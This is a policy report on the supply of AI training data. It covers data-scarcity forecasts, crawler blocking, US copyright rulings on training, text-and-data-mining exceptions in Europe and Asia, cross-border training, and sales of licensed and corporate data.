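Most discussions of scarcity rely on an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They forecast that public text will run out between 2026 and 2032.

An earlier version, from 2022, projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. That proved too pessimistic, partly because carefully filtered web pages worked about as well as books and other curated sources. It is too early to judge the later forecast. Qwen 3's 36 trillion tokens equal about an eighth of the central estimate, and developers now add repeated and synthetic text, so running out is likely to mean a gradual rise in costs instead of a sudden stop.

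If terms of service restricted 45% of the whole stock of text, as they do for C4, strict compliance would still leave about 165 trillion tokens, more than four times what Qwen 3 used. But much of that text is hard to reach. The Olmo team's 36.5 terabytes of cleaned Common Crawl pages amount to roughly 9 trillion tokens at four bytes per token. A developer that depends on Common Crawl is much closer to running out of text than one with its own search index.

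### Who loses most

Large developers are well protected from crawler blocks because they hold old crawls and can pay for licences. Some also run search engines that publishers are reluctant to block. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 9.8% of the tokens blocked Google's AI crawler, while sites with only 1.0% blocked Google Search. Blocking AI crawlers may also reduce a publisher's traffic. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked them lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

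Blocking through robots.txt favors newcomers, because the rules mostly name well-known crawlers. Sites with 25.9% of the tokens blocked OpenAI, while sites with only 4.9% blocked Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer. Network blocking puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because Cloudflare turns away unverified bots by default and a new company has to establish its identity first.

Crawler blocks probably hurt academic researchers most. They rarely have their own crawlers or licensing budgets, and they depend on Common Crawl, which publishers block precisely because AI companies use it. Thunderbit found that 16.3% of sites block Common Crawl's crawler, more than any other. More than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, many on subjects other than AI. Researchers are also among the most likely to obey opt-outs, so they lose data that less compliant developers can still collect.

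### Answers to the five questions

1. **Capability lost.** Close to none in general ability under the opt-outs of early 2025, and a small amount in biomedicine. A rule that allowed only openly licensed text would cost more, first in everyday common sense and then in scale.
2. **Existing copies.** Anyone who wants the older text can have it, including developers in countries the restriction is meant to slow.
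3. **Cost of a substitute.** Very low for general text, because other sites cover the same ground. Specialist and recent material costs more, and a developer may have to license it.
4. **Lasting value.** Old pages remain useful for language and general knowledge. News and software documentation need constant renewal, so a block on future pages has most effect there.
5. **Detection and reversal.** A site's logs record a crawler that gives its real name, but not one that poses as a human visitor, and they show nothing about a developer who uses an old archive. Removing the text from a finished model usually means repeating pretraining.

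## United States copyright suits over training data

Rights holders can still sue after a developer has copied their pages. Developers make copies of text when they download, clean and store it for training, and in the United States each copy infringes copyright unless the developer has permission or a defence. The relevant defence is fair use, which permits some copying of protected works without a licence. Judges have ruled on fair use in three prominent training cases since the start of 2025. The maker of a legal search engine lost, while two chatbot makers won on training itself, although one of them then paid $1.5 billion over how it had obtained its books.

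### The four factors

The Copyright Act lists four factors. A judge weighs them together, and the developer has to prove the defence.

1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Developers describe the purpose of training as learning patterns in language, while rights holders point to the product that the model ends up in.
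2. The nature of the work. Novels get more protection than factual writing, and unpublished work gets more than published work.
3. The amount taken. Training usually copies whole works, which counts against the developer unless the purpose requires it.
4. The effect on the market for the work. A model might reproduce passages, deprive the owner of licence fees for training, or generate rival works.

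The law firm Klehr notes that the trial judge in the Ross case gave the fourth factor the most weight and the first factor the second most. Judges disagree mostly about these two factors.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which had collected books for a permanent library of "all the books in the world" from which it could choose texts for training. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, according to the legal blog IP Update, and had also bought print books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

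In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), William Alsup, a federal trial judge in the Northern District of California, considered each kind of copy separately. He found that the training was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. The plaintiffs, who were authors, had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. They feared a wave of competing works, but Alsup compared this objection to complaining that schools teach children to write well. IPWatchdog (2025) reports that he also accepted that copying whole books was necessary for training.

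The court also found that scanning the purchased books was fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced its print copies "with more convenient space-saving and searchable digital copies" (quoted by the lawyer Barry Sookman, 2025) and had not shared the digital copies with anyone.

Alsup ruled that the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic had kept pirated files even after deciding never to train on them again, so training could not justify the collection. In extracts from the order on ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that follows these cases, he also called pirating books that are otherwise available "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if a developer trains on them immediately and then discards them, but he did not rest his decision on that rule. He sent the claims over the pirated library to trial.

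### What the settlement paid for

The trial never took place. In July 2025 Alsup allowed the three authors to represent other owners of the pirated books, and in September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval on 25 September. It covered about 482,000 works, at roughly $3,000 per work before lawyers' fees.

Anthropic had a strong reason to settle. The owner of a work registered in time can claim statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 works, the minimum would have been about $360 million and the maximum about $72 billion.

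The list of works was about 7% as long as the list of downloaded files. Many files were duplicates, and the class excluded books without a standard book number or a timely copyright registration. Spread over all seven million files, the payment comes to a little over $200 per file.

The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not to delete or retrain any model. It covers only past claims, so Anthropic gets no licence for future training, and authors can still sue over Claude's output.

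### Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen authors sued Meta, which had also downloaded books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Two days after the Bartz order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). He too found the training highly transformative, but unlike Alsup, he treated the pirate downloads as part of the training purpose. The two judges therefore disagree on whether a developer may use a pirated copy if it does so only for training.

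The authors argued that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected both arguments. Llama could not produce more than 50 words from any of the books, even when an expert tried to make it. He thought the claim about lost fees was circular, because anyone who relies on fair use avoids paying a fee.

Chhabria found a third argument, market dilution, "far more promising", according to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025). People can use a model trained on books to generate vast numbers of competing books, and a reader who buys one of them may not buy a human author's, even if the generated book copies no sentences. Chhabria doubted that famous authors would lose many sales. But he thought the generated books could keep "the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed",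 Publishers Weekly reports.

The thirteen authors had not raised this theory in their complaint or their own motion for judgment, and they offered almost no evidence for it. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) wrote that any evidence a jury could have used would have sent the fourth factor to trial. Chhabria wrote that the ruling showed only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments", and that plaintiffs with better evidence of market effects would often win.

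Such a record may be hard to build. A novelist would need sales figures that separate the effect of AI-written books from everything else that affects sales. The problem that arose with ablations also applies here, because a model trained without one novelist's books will write about as well as before. The fourth factor partly solves this, because judges ask what would happen if copying of the same kind became widespread. But a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright novels could also flood the market, so plaintiffs would have to show how much the unlicensed books add.

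The US Copyright Office had already backed the dilution theory in May 2025, in a pre-publication report called *Generative AI Training*. The report, which does not bind the courts, concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. Non-commercial research was the easiest case to defend, and the hardest was commercial use of huge collections, especially from illegal sources, to produce content that competes with the originals. The Office recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now.

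### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence was a start-up whose search engine answered legal questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which are free of copyright. Its competitor Westlaw, part of Thomson Reuters, adds "headnotes" to opinions. Each headnote briefly summarises a legal point and links to the relevant passage. Westlaw refused Ross a licence, so Ross hired a contractor to write training material.

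The contractor and its subcontractor produced about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters based questions on thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, and the passage graded "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in the federal trial court in Delaware, ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use. As Ballard Spahr explains, he counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against Ross, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used its data for training. This is close to the licence-fee argument that Chhabria called circular four months later.

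The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision on 29 September 2026, in the first US appellate ruling on AI training and fair use. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She also wrote that Ross's system "was not a generative AI", because it returned existing passages and created no new expression.

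Ross argued that its users never saw a headnote because the headnotes only trained the system. As Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the judges accepted that this arguably made Ross's use slightly different. But both companies used headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the judges called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". Courts in earlier cases had allowed programmers to copy software because they needed to do so to reach parts that copyright does not protect. Ross had no such need, because it could have written its questions from the free opinions. It used the headnotes because that was quicker, and the court said that "ease is not a justification for copying".

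Ross had used less than 0.1% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. Bibas had decided the third factor in Ross's favour, but the appeals court treated each headnote as a complete work and found that Ross had taken more than it needed. On the fourth factor, Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

| Factor | Bartz: training | Bartz: pirated library | Kadrey | Ross: appeal |
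| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | For the developer | Against | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against | Slightly for |
| Amount taken | For | Against | For | Against |
| Market effect | For | Against | For, because evidence was lacking | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross asked the full Third Circuit in November to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question".

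### How each side reads Ross

In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) argues for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, that the court's method extends well beyond legal search. The court considered the purpose of the finished product, not just the training step. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that summarises the news has much the same purpose as a newspaper, and an image generator can do the job of a stock-photo library. Ross lost even though it never showed users the headnotes, so a developer may not be safe just because its model never repeats its training text. Many developers that scrape pages could have asked for a licence, so the court's remark about ease is awkward for them. World IP Review's *Why Thomson Reuters v Ross is no 'ordinary copyright case'* also predicts that plaintiffs and judges will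 reuse the court's framing.

Developers can argue that the court limited its own ruling. Ross copied a direct competitor's material to build a substitute for it and had a free alternative, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and does not replace any single work. Both judges who have ruled on chatbots in these cases found the training highly transformative. In April 2026, the Third Circuit sided with UpCodes, a company that uses copyrighted technical standards, and found its use transformative. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, sees that decision as a possible but difficult path to victory for AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the Ross ruling at a step before fair use, arguing that the court misapplied "merger". Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect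 wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, which may be true of a one-sentence statement of a legal rule.

The ruling poses the greatest legal risk to developers who train specialised models on one company's expert material and then compete for its customers. It applies to general-purpose chatbots only by analogy. It also binds only the federal trial courts within the Third Circuit, while many of the largest suits are in California and New York.

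### Suits with evidence about outputs

*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. Several other suits concern what models produce, an issue that played little part in Bartz. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that ChatGPT could repeat its articles almost word for word. Music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics, also in 2023. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters. If a model reproduces protected work, the developer will find it harder to argue that training served a different purpose.

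In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, narrowed another legal basis for suing over training data. It rejected a claim by programmers who had published code on GitHub and sued over models trained on it. They had relied on a law against removing authors' names and copyright notices. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case.

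### Do the suits restrict training?

None of these three cases has stopped anyone from training a chatbot. US law lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies, and the New York Times has asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models and training sets that contain its work. The judges in Bartz, Kadrey and Ross did not order any such destruction, and the Anthropic settlement requires the company to destroy files but not models. Regulators have ordered companies to delete models, but under other laws.

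Copyright suits also take much longer to resolve than language models take to become outdated. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020 and was still defending its victory in late 2026.

The suits put a price on copying, but a leading developer can pay it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and training. Anthropic's settlement equals about 30% of that, and about 12% of the $13 billion that Anthropic raised from investors in the month it settled. The settlement is still large enough to give developers good reason to avoid another, and some have signed licences under threat of suit.

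The clearest effect is on where developers get their copies. If buying and scanning a used book costs $20, the 482,000 books in the settlement would have cost less than $10 million, under 1% of what Anthropic paid. After Bartz, a developer has a strong reason to buy books rather than pirate them, but the model learns the same text either way, so the suit restricted piracy without restricting capability. It may even have weakened publishers' position in licensing talks, since a developer can buy a second-hand copy instead of paying HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a title. A publisher can still offer clean files, unpublished material and freedom from lawsuits.

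Buying copies works less well as a way to avoid liability when the material isn't sold in copies that buyers can keep. Westlaw, for example, gives subscribers access under terms that limit how they may use its headnotes. Ross's lawful alternative was to pay people to write questions from the free court opinions, which would have taken longer but was clearly possible.

Damages are a much heavier burden for newcomers because they depend on the number of works copied, not on the developer's revenue. Renting the chips for the larger Olmo 3 model would cost about $2.75 million, roughly the settlement price of 900 books. Books3, one of the pirate collections that Anthropic used, holds nearly 200,000 books. At the minimum of $750 each, damages for the whole collection would come to about $150 million if every title qualified. Ross closed its platform in 2021, before any damages were awarded, citing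 the cost of the lawsuit. Bibas ruled against it four years later.

Open projects are also more exposed to these suits because they publish their training data, which rights holders can search for their own works. A developer that discloses nothing may escape notice until a court forces it to hand over records, so the suits give developers a reason to keep their training data secret. An open project can protect itself by using only openly licensed text, as Kandpal and colleagues did, but it then has far less text to work with.

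Foreign developers are the hardest to reach. US copyright law mainly covers copying that takes place in the United States, and courts in Europe and Asia apply their own rules. DeepSeek's 2024 paper on DeepSeek-VL lists e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library, among the model's training data. An American author could try to sue, but would struggle to collect damages from a company that copied the books in China and has few assets in the United States. A foreign company has more to lose if it sells to American customers than if it only releases a model's parameters for free.

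AI companies cite this imbalance to argue for fair use. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that Ross told the Third Circuit in March 2026 that fair use in training was "paramount" to national security, because the government relies on AI models that need training data. The argument is stronger for a small American company that one judgment could bankrupt than for a leading developer, which can buy the books for a tiny fraction of what it spends on computing.

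## Text-and-data-mining rules in Europe, Britain and Asia

Several governments outside the United States have permitted training by statute instead of leaving the question to judges. They usually do this through a text-and-data-mining exception, a copyright rule that permits copying works to analyse them by computer. These exceptions differ most in whether a copyright owner can refuse, and a developer refused in one country can try to train in another.

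### The two European exceptions

The EU's 2019 copyright directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to produce information such as patterns and correlations. It requires every member state to provide two copyright exceptions for mining.

Article 3 covers text and data mining for scientific research by universities, other public-interest research organisations, and institutions such as libraries and museums. They may copy anything they can lawfully access, such as journals they subscribe to, and keep the copies securely to check their results. Copyright owners can't opt out, and a contract term that forbids this mining has no effect. An institute doesn't qualify if a company controls it and gets preferential access to its results.

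Article 4 is open to anyone, including commercial developers. It works in four steps:

1. The developer needs lawful access. A free page on the open web qualifies, and so does a paid subscription.
2. The developer checks whether the owner has expressly reserved the right to mine the work. For online material, the directive gives machine-readable means as the example of an appropriate reservation.
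3. If there is no reservation, the developer may copy the work without asking or paying, and may keep the copy for as long as the mining requires.
4. If there is one, Article 4 gives no permission. The developer needs a licence or another exception, and copying without either is infringement.

It is less clear how a new opt-out affects a copy that a developer has already made lawfully. The developer can cite the right to keep copies, but each new training run makes further copies, and the owner could argue that those need permission.

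### The Szpunar opinion

The directive predates ChatGPT, and lawyers have argued about whether training a language model counts as mining. The question reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) after Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. One of the publisher's free news sites had reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini summarised the article for a user and added a pool and its dimensions, which the article never mentioned. Like Company also alleged that Google had trained Gemini on its articles. A Budapest court sent the CJEU four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

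Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general at the CJEU, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. An advocate general proposes a solution, which the judges often follow but are free to reject. The judges then began deliberating, and KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reported on 4 November that the Court had not set a date for its judgment.

Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the training questions, for two reasons given in the Court's press release, CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). First, nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Second, Like Company relied on a special right of press publishers that covers only the "online use" of their publications, and training is not an online use. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, had already called the Hungarian court's request "factually murky" and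 urged the judges to be cautious.

Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, still gave a view on training for completeness, but warned that some of what he wrote on these hypothetical matters was provisional. He concluded that Article 4 generally permits training on protected works. He found nothing to change that conclusion in the three-step test, a rule in international copyright law that allows exceptions only in special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner.

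*The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) goes through Szpunar's opinion point by point, including the economic premises behind that result. Szpunar accepted that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce licence revenue. But he thought that licensing works one by one would be expensive, and that copyright does not protect anyone against competition as such. In the United States, Judge Bibas has been more receptive to the complaint about lost licence fees, and Judge Chhabria to the one about competing books. If the CJEU adopts Szpunar's reasoning, an author in Europe who has not opted out will find it hard to use either argument to stop training on their work.

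Under Szpunar's two limits, as KIberblick explains them, a developer may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protection, and must respect opt-outs. Anthropic's pirated library would therefore probably fail the first step of Article 4.

### When an opt-out counts

Szpunar accepted robots.txt as a common way to opt out. He also accepted Google-Extended, a name that a site can list in robots.txt to refuse Gemini training without blocking Google's search crawler. He thought even a sentence in a site's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

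German courts have considered whether an opt-out written in ordinary language is machine-readable, in a case against LAION, a German non-profit that built a dataset of nearly six billion links to images with captions. To check that the captions matched, LAION downloaded the pictures, including one by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock-photo site whose terms prohibited automated downloading. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court held that LAION's copying was scientific research, so the opt-out didn't matter. The judges added that modern software might be able to read a prohibition written in ordinary language. In December 2025 the appeal court in Hamburg also ruled for LAION, but it found that the site's prohibition had not been machine-readable when LAION copied the picture in 2021. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

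Under this approach, the same sentence in a site's terms of service can gain legal force as crawlers get better at understanding it. The effect could be large, because in Longpre and colleagues' count for C4, restrictive terms of service covered about nine times as much text as full robots.txt blocks did. European law could close either the larger or the smaller share of the web to commercial developers, depending on whether judges expect crawlers to understand legal prose. No one has measured what losing the larger share would do to a leading model, and Fan and colleagues tested only the loss of sites that block crawlers.

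A shared opt-out signal would settle much of this. KIberblick reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to honour a common robots.txt signal for opting out of training. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, argues that opt-outs work only if everyone can tell which ones are valid.

The research exception covered only the copies LAION made. Its dataset contains links to images, so a company that wants the images has to download them itself. A commercial company doing this in the EU must rely on Article 4 and obey the opt-outs.

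### Whether the model itself is a copy

These exceptions cover copies that developers make while building a model. If the finished model also contains copies, a copyright owner may have a claim wherever someone stores or distributes the model.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters and that this was a reproduction in the legal sense. The court reasoned that the text-and-data-mining exception covers copies made for analysis, but not song lyrics memorised by a model. OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering an appeal.

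A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in a suit by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had alleged that Stability AI trained the model on millions of Getty photographs. By the trial, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in Britain and dropped the training claims.

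Getty's remaining claim was about imports. Under British law, someone who imports an article can be liable if making that article in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this applied to Stable Diffusion's parameters (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument because a model that "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an infringing copy (quoted in Engadget, *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*). She then let Getty appeal. She called the point "both novel and important" and thought the appeal had a real prospect of success (UK High Court, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*).

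Hannes Snellman, a Nordic law firm, describes the conclusions in the GEMA and Getty cases as completely different. The facts also differed, since GEMA could show the court that the model output whole verses, while Getty had abandoned its claims about outputs. An English judge might well find that a model that reproduces song lyrics stores them.

### Japan, Singapore and Britain

Japan amended its copyright law in 2018 to allow for machine learning. Article 30-4 lets anyone use a work, commercially or not, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it, and lists data analysis as an example of a permitted use. The article contains no opt-out and no explicit requirement of lawful access, but it does not cover uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. In guidance published in 2024, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gave an example of such a use: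 copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The agency also considered that training a model to reproduce particular works has a purpose of enjoyment, so the article does not cover it.

Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits commercial users as well as researchers to copy works for "computational data analysis". The developer needs lawful access to the works, which rules out bypassing a paywall, and may not knowingly use pirated copies. It may share its copies only to let others verify results or to collaborate on research. Copyright owners can't remove this permission by contract, so a ban on mining in a site's terms of use has no effect.

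| Rule | Who may mine | Condition on access | Can the owner refuse? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 3 | Research and cultural institutions, for scientific research | Lawful access | No |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone | Lawful access | Yes, by an opt-out |
| Britain | Anyone, for non-commercial research | Lawful access | No |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone not seeking to enjoy the work | None stated | No, but unreasonable harm ends the permission |
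| Singapore, section 244 | Anyone | Lawful access, and no knowing use of pirated copies | No |

Britain is the strictest of these places for commercial developers, who generally need a licence. DLA Piper (2026) lists the four options on which the government consulted: leaving the law alone, requiring a licence in every case, permitting mining with no opt-out, or permitting it with an opt-out. The government first favoured the opt-out. After a backlash, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced on 18 March 2026 that the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. That left no active proposal for a training exception. Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the government's report also raised the possibility of a statutory licence or a levy to pay rights holders, but committed only to gathering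 evidence and watching other countries.

### Training abroad and selling the model back

Suppose a company in Berlin wants to train a model on ten million articles whose publishers have opted out of text and data mining. It rents servers and chips in Japan, crawls the publishers' sites from there, trains the model and offers it to customers in Germany and Britain.

German copyright law probably doesn't apply to the training. *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* (Poesen, 2025) explains that EU conflict-of-laws rules point to the country where the training took place. The company still has to be careful about where it makes copies, because if it crawls the articles in Berlin and then sends the files to Tokyo, it has already copied them in Germany. Szpunar discussed training outside the EU, but in the hypothetical part of his opinion. If the judges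 follow his advice and declare the training questions inadmissible, they will leave the issue undecided.

Moving to Japan is also cheap. If renting chips cost 10% more there (an invented figure), relocating a training run the size of Olmo 3's would add about $275,000, plus the cost of lawyers and new servers. If the company takes the cheapest route, it would not pay publishers who opted out much more than that total for a licence, unless some other law made the model hard to sell in Europe.

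The EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. Under Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this duty applies wherever the training took place, which is meant to stop developers from gaining an advantage by moving. Offering access online counts as putting a model on the market. Open-weight developers have the same duty, although the Act exempts many of them from other paperwork.

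A recital helps to interpret a law but cannot create a duty on its own. The Berlin company could therefore argue that it has fully complied with EU copyright law, because that law never applied to copying in Japan. In *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, Quintais (2025) asks whether a model trained lawfully under foreign rules can be released in the EU at all. He told MLex that the recital introduces more confusion than clarity (*If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality*, 2025). The European Commission could answer that the duty works like a product standard, which can apply to imported goods even if they were made lawfully abroad. The recital's wording favours the Commission, but the binding article doesn't mention foreign training, so a court could rule either way.

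Enforcement has barely begun. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model. A publisher cannot sue for damages under the Act, but it can complain and consult the summary of training data that each provider must publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code of practice in 2025 that commits them to following robots.txt, while Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

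Rules about what a model produces are much harder to escape by moving. Szpunar found that the press publishers' right can apply to Gemini's answers without extending beyond the EU's territory. In his view, a chatbot can infringe that right if it gets past a paywall, or if its answer follows an article's wording so closely that nobody needs to read the original. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* notes that recent EU laws tend to apply to a foreign service when it targets people in the EU. A company that sells subscriptions in Germany clearly meets that test.

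| Rule | Does it reach the model trained in Japan? |
| --- | --- |
| EU opt-outs, under copyright law | Probably not, if all the crawling, storage and training took place abroad |
| British law on importing infringing copies | Not under the Getty ruling, unless the model stores copies of works |
| German law on memorised works | Possibly, if someone copies the parameters onto a machine in Germany |
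| The AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs | Yes, on the Commission's likely reading, once the company offers the model in the EU |
| Rights over the model's answers | Yes, when answers reproduce protected wording for customers in the EU |

Biga argues that rules on a model's outputs may protect creators better than rules on its training. Output rules suit a copyright owner worried about substitutes for its articles, but they don't help a government that wants to limit capability, because a developer can filter copied sentences out of the outputs and keep everything else the model learned from them.

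The British position is the weakest for controlling AI capability. Requiring a licence for all commercial training would bind companies that train in Britain, but their competitors could train in Japan or Singapore and still sell in Britain. To prevent this, the government would need an import rule that covers models even when they contain no copies of copyrighted works, and the High Court found no such rule in existing law.

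The AI Act gives the EU more leverage, but only over companies that want European customers. A Chinese developer that sells only at home can ignore European opt-outs. If it publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download, the Commission could order it to withdraw the model from the EU, but European users may already have copied it thousands of times.

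## Licensed and private data

Copyright exceptions let a developer copy material it can already access, but they don't oblige anyone to hand over unpublished files. A developer that wants a hospital's records or a company's internal messages has to make a deal with whoever holds them. Other private data is never sold, because the companies that collect it through their own products keep it.

### What publishers and archives sell

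Companies pay for forum posts, photographs, journal articles and medical records to train AI. In one of the best-known deals, Google pays $60 million a year for Reddit posts. Shutterstock, a stock-photo library, earned $104 million from licensing to AI developers in 2023. Medical data can cost more. In April 2025 the drug company AstraZeneca and the start-up Pathos agreed to pay $200 million to Tempus, which holds de-identified records of cancer patients, for data and help building a cancer model.

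News publishers usually sell to several developers. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reports that Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years. OpenAI's earlier five-year deal with News Corp is worth about the same per year, so the first sale doesn't seem to have lowered the price of the second. In November 2026, Anthropic signed its first paid news licence, for an undisclosed sum, with the Associated Press, which already supplied OpenAI and Google (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*).

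The AP deal gave Claude polling data to answer questions as news came in on the night of the US midterm elections. Licensing deals now cover such uses more often and training less often, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Payment terms vary. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the magazine publisher People Inc. described its agreement with Meta as "all-you-can-eat", while Amazon pays the British newspaper group Reach based on how much it uses Reach's articles. Yahoo has joined a collective licence that also pays publishers by use, an arrangement that *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) compares to music streaming.

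A publisher that ends such a deal can keep its new articles out of a chatbot's answers, but it can't undo earlier training.

### The records of failed companies

Developers now also want records of how people work. For example, when an employee can't log in to a website, a support ticket describes the problem, engineers discuss the cause on Slack (a workplace messaging service), someone emails the solution, and a code repository records the fix. These records show an AI agent how a team solved a problem from start to finish, which public web pages rarely do.

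Start-ups that are closing down have become a regular source of private training data. SimpleClosure, which handles their paperwork, began brokering data sales in 2026 and had handled more than 150 deals by October. Sellers typically received $10,000 to $100,000, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* reports that one of them, the transcription company cielo24, sold a 13-year archive of messages, emails and support tickets.

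Buyers also approach healthy companies. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of Warmly, a start-up that had just announced its sale to a larger company, but the founder refused. The Chinese news site ifeng also reports, in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), that the data broker Protege had handled at least $100 million of deals by August 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

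The largest known sale of company records was by Spirit Airlines, a US carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Google opened the bidding at $5 million, and Mercor offered $5.2 million. Mercor would have paid $7 million if it could receive the raw data and remove the personal details itself, according to ifeng's *谷歌花1000万美元买下破产公司数据 聊天记录也能成为值钱资产* (2026). Google won with a bid of $10 million, and Mercor's final bid was $7.5 million. The sale excluded customer data.

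Early reports put the total at 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. SmarterArticles cites a later court filing that puts it at 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items. Google paid about 1.7 cents per message by the first count and about 0.4 cents by the second.

Under the original agreement, Google could choose the firm that removed personal details, and had to pay for the work. Constantin (2026), in *Spirit Airlines data*, points out that the process also had to preserve "referential integrity". For example, the firm might replace a person's name with the same code in every email and chat, so that a model can still follow who did what. This consistency also makes it easier to identify the person.

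The flight attendants' union objected to the sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google, and 121 members of Congress criticised it. Google then agreed to leave out medical, disciplinary and identity records, to accept a review by an independent assessor chosen with the union, and not to try to identify anyone. A judge approved the sale on those terms on 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

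| Seller and buyer | Data | Price | Other AI buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News Corp to Meta | News articles | Up to $50 million a year for three years | OpenAI |
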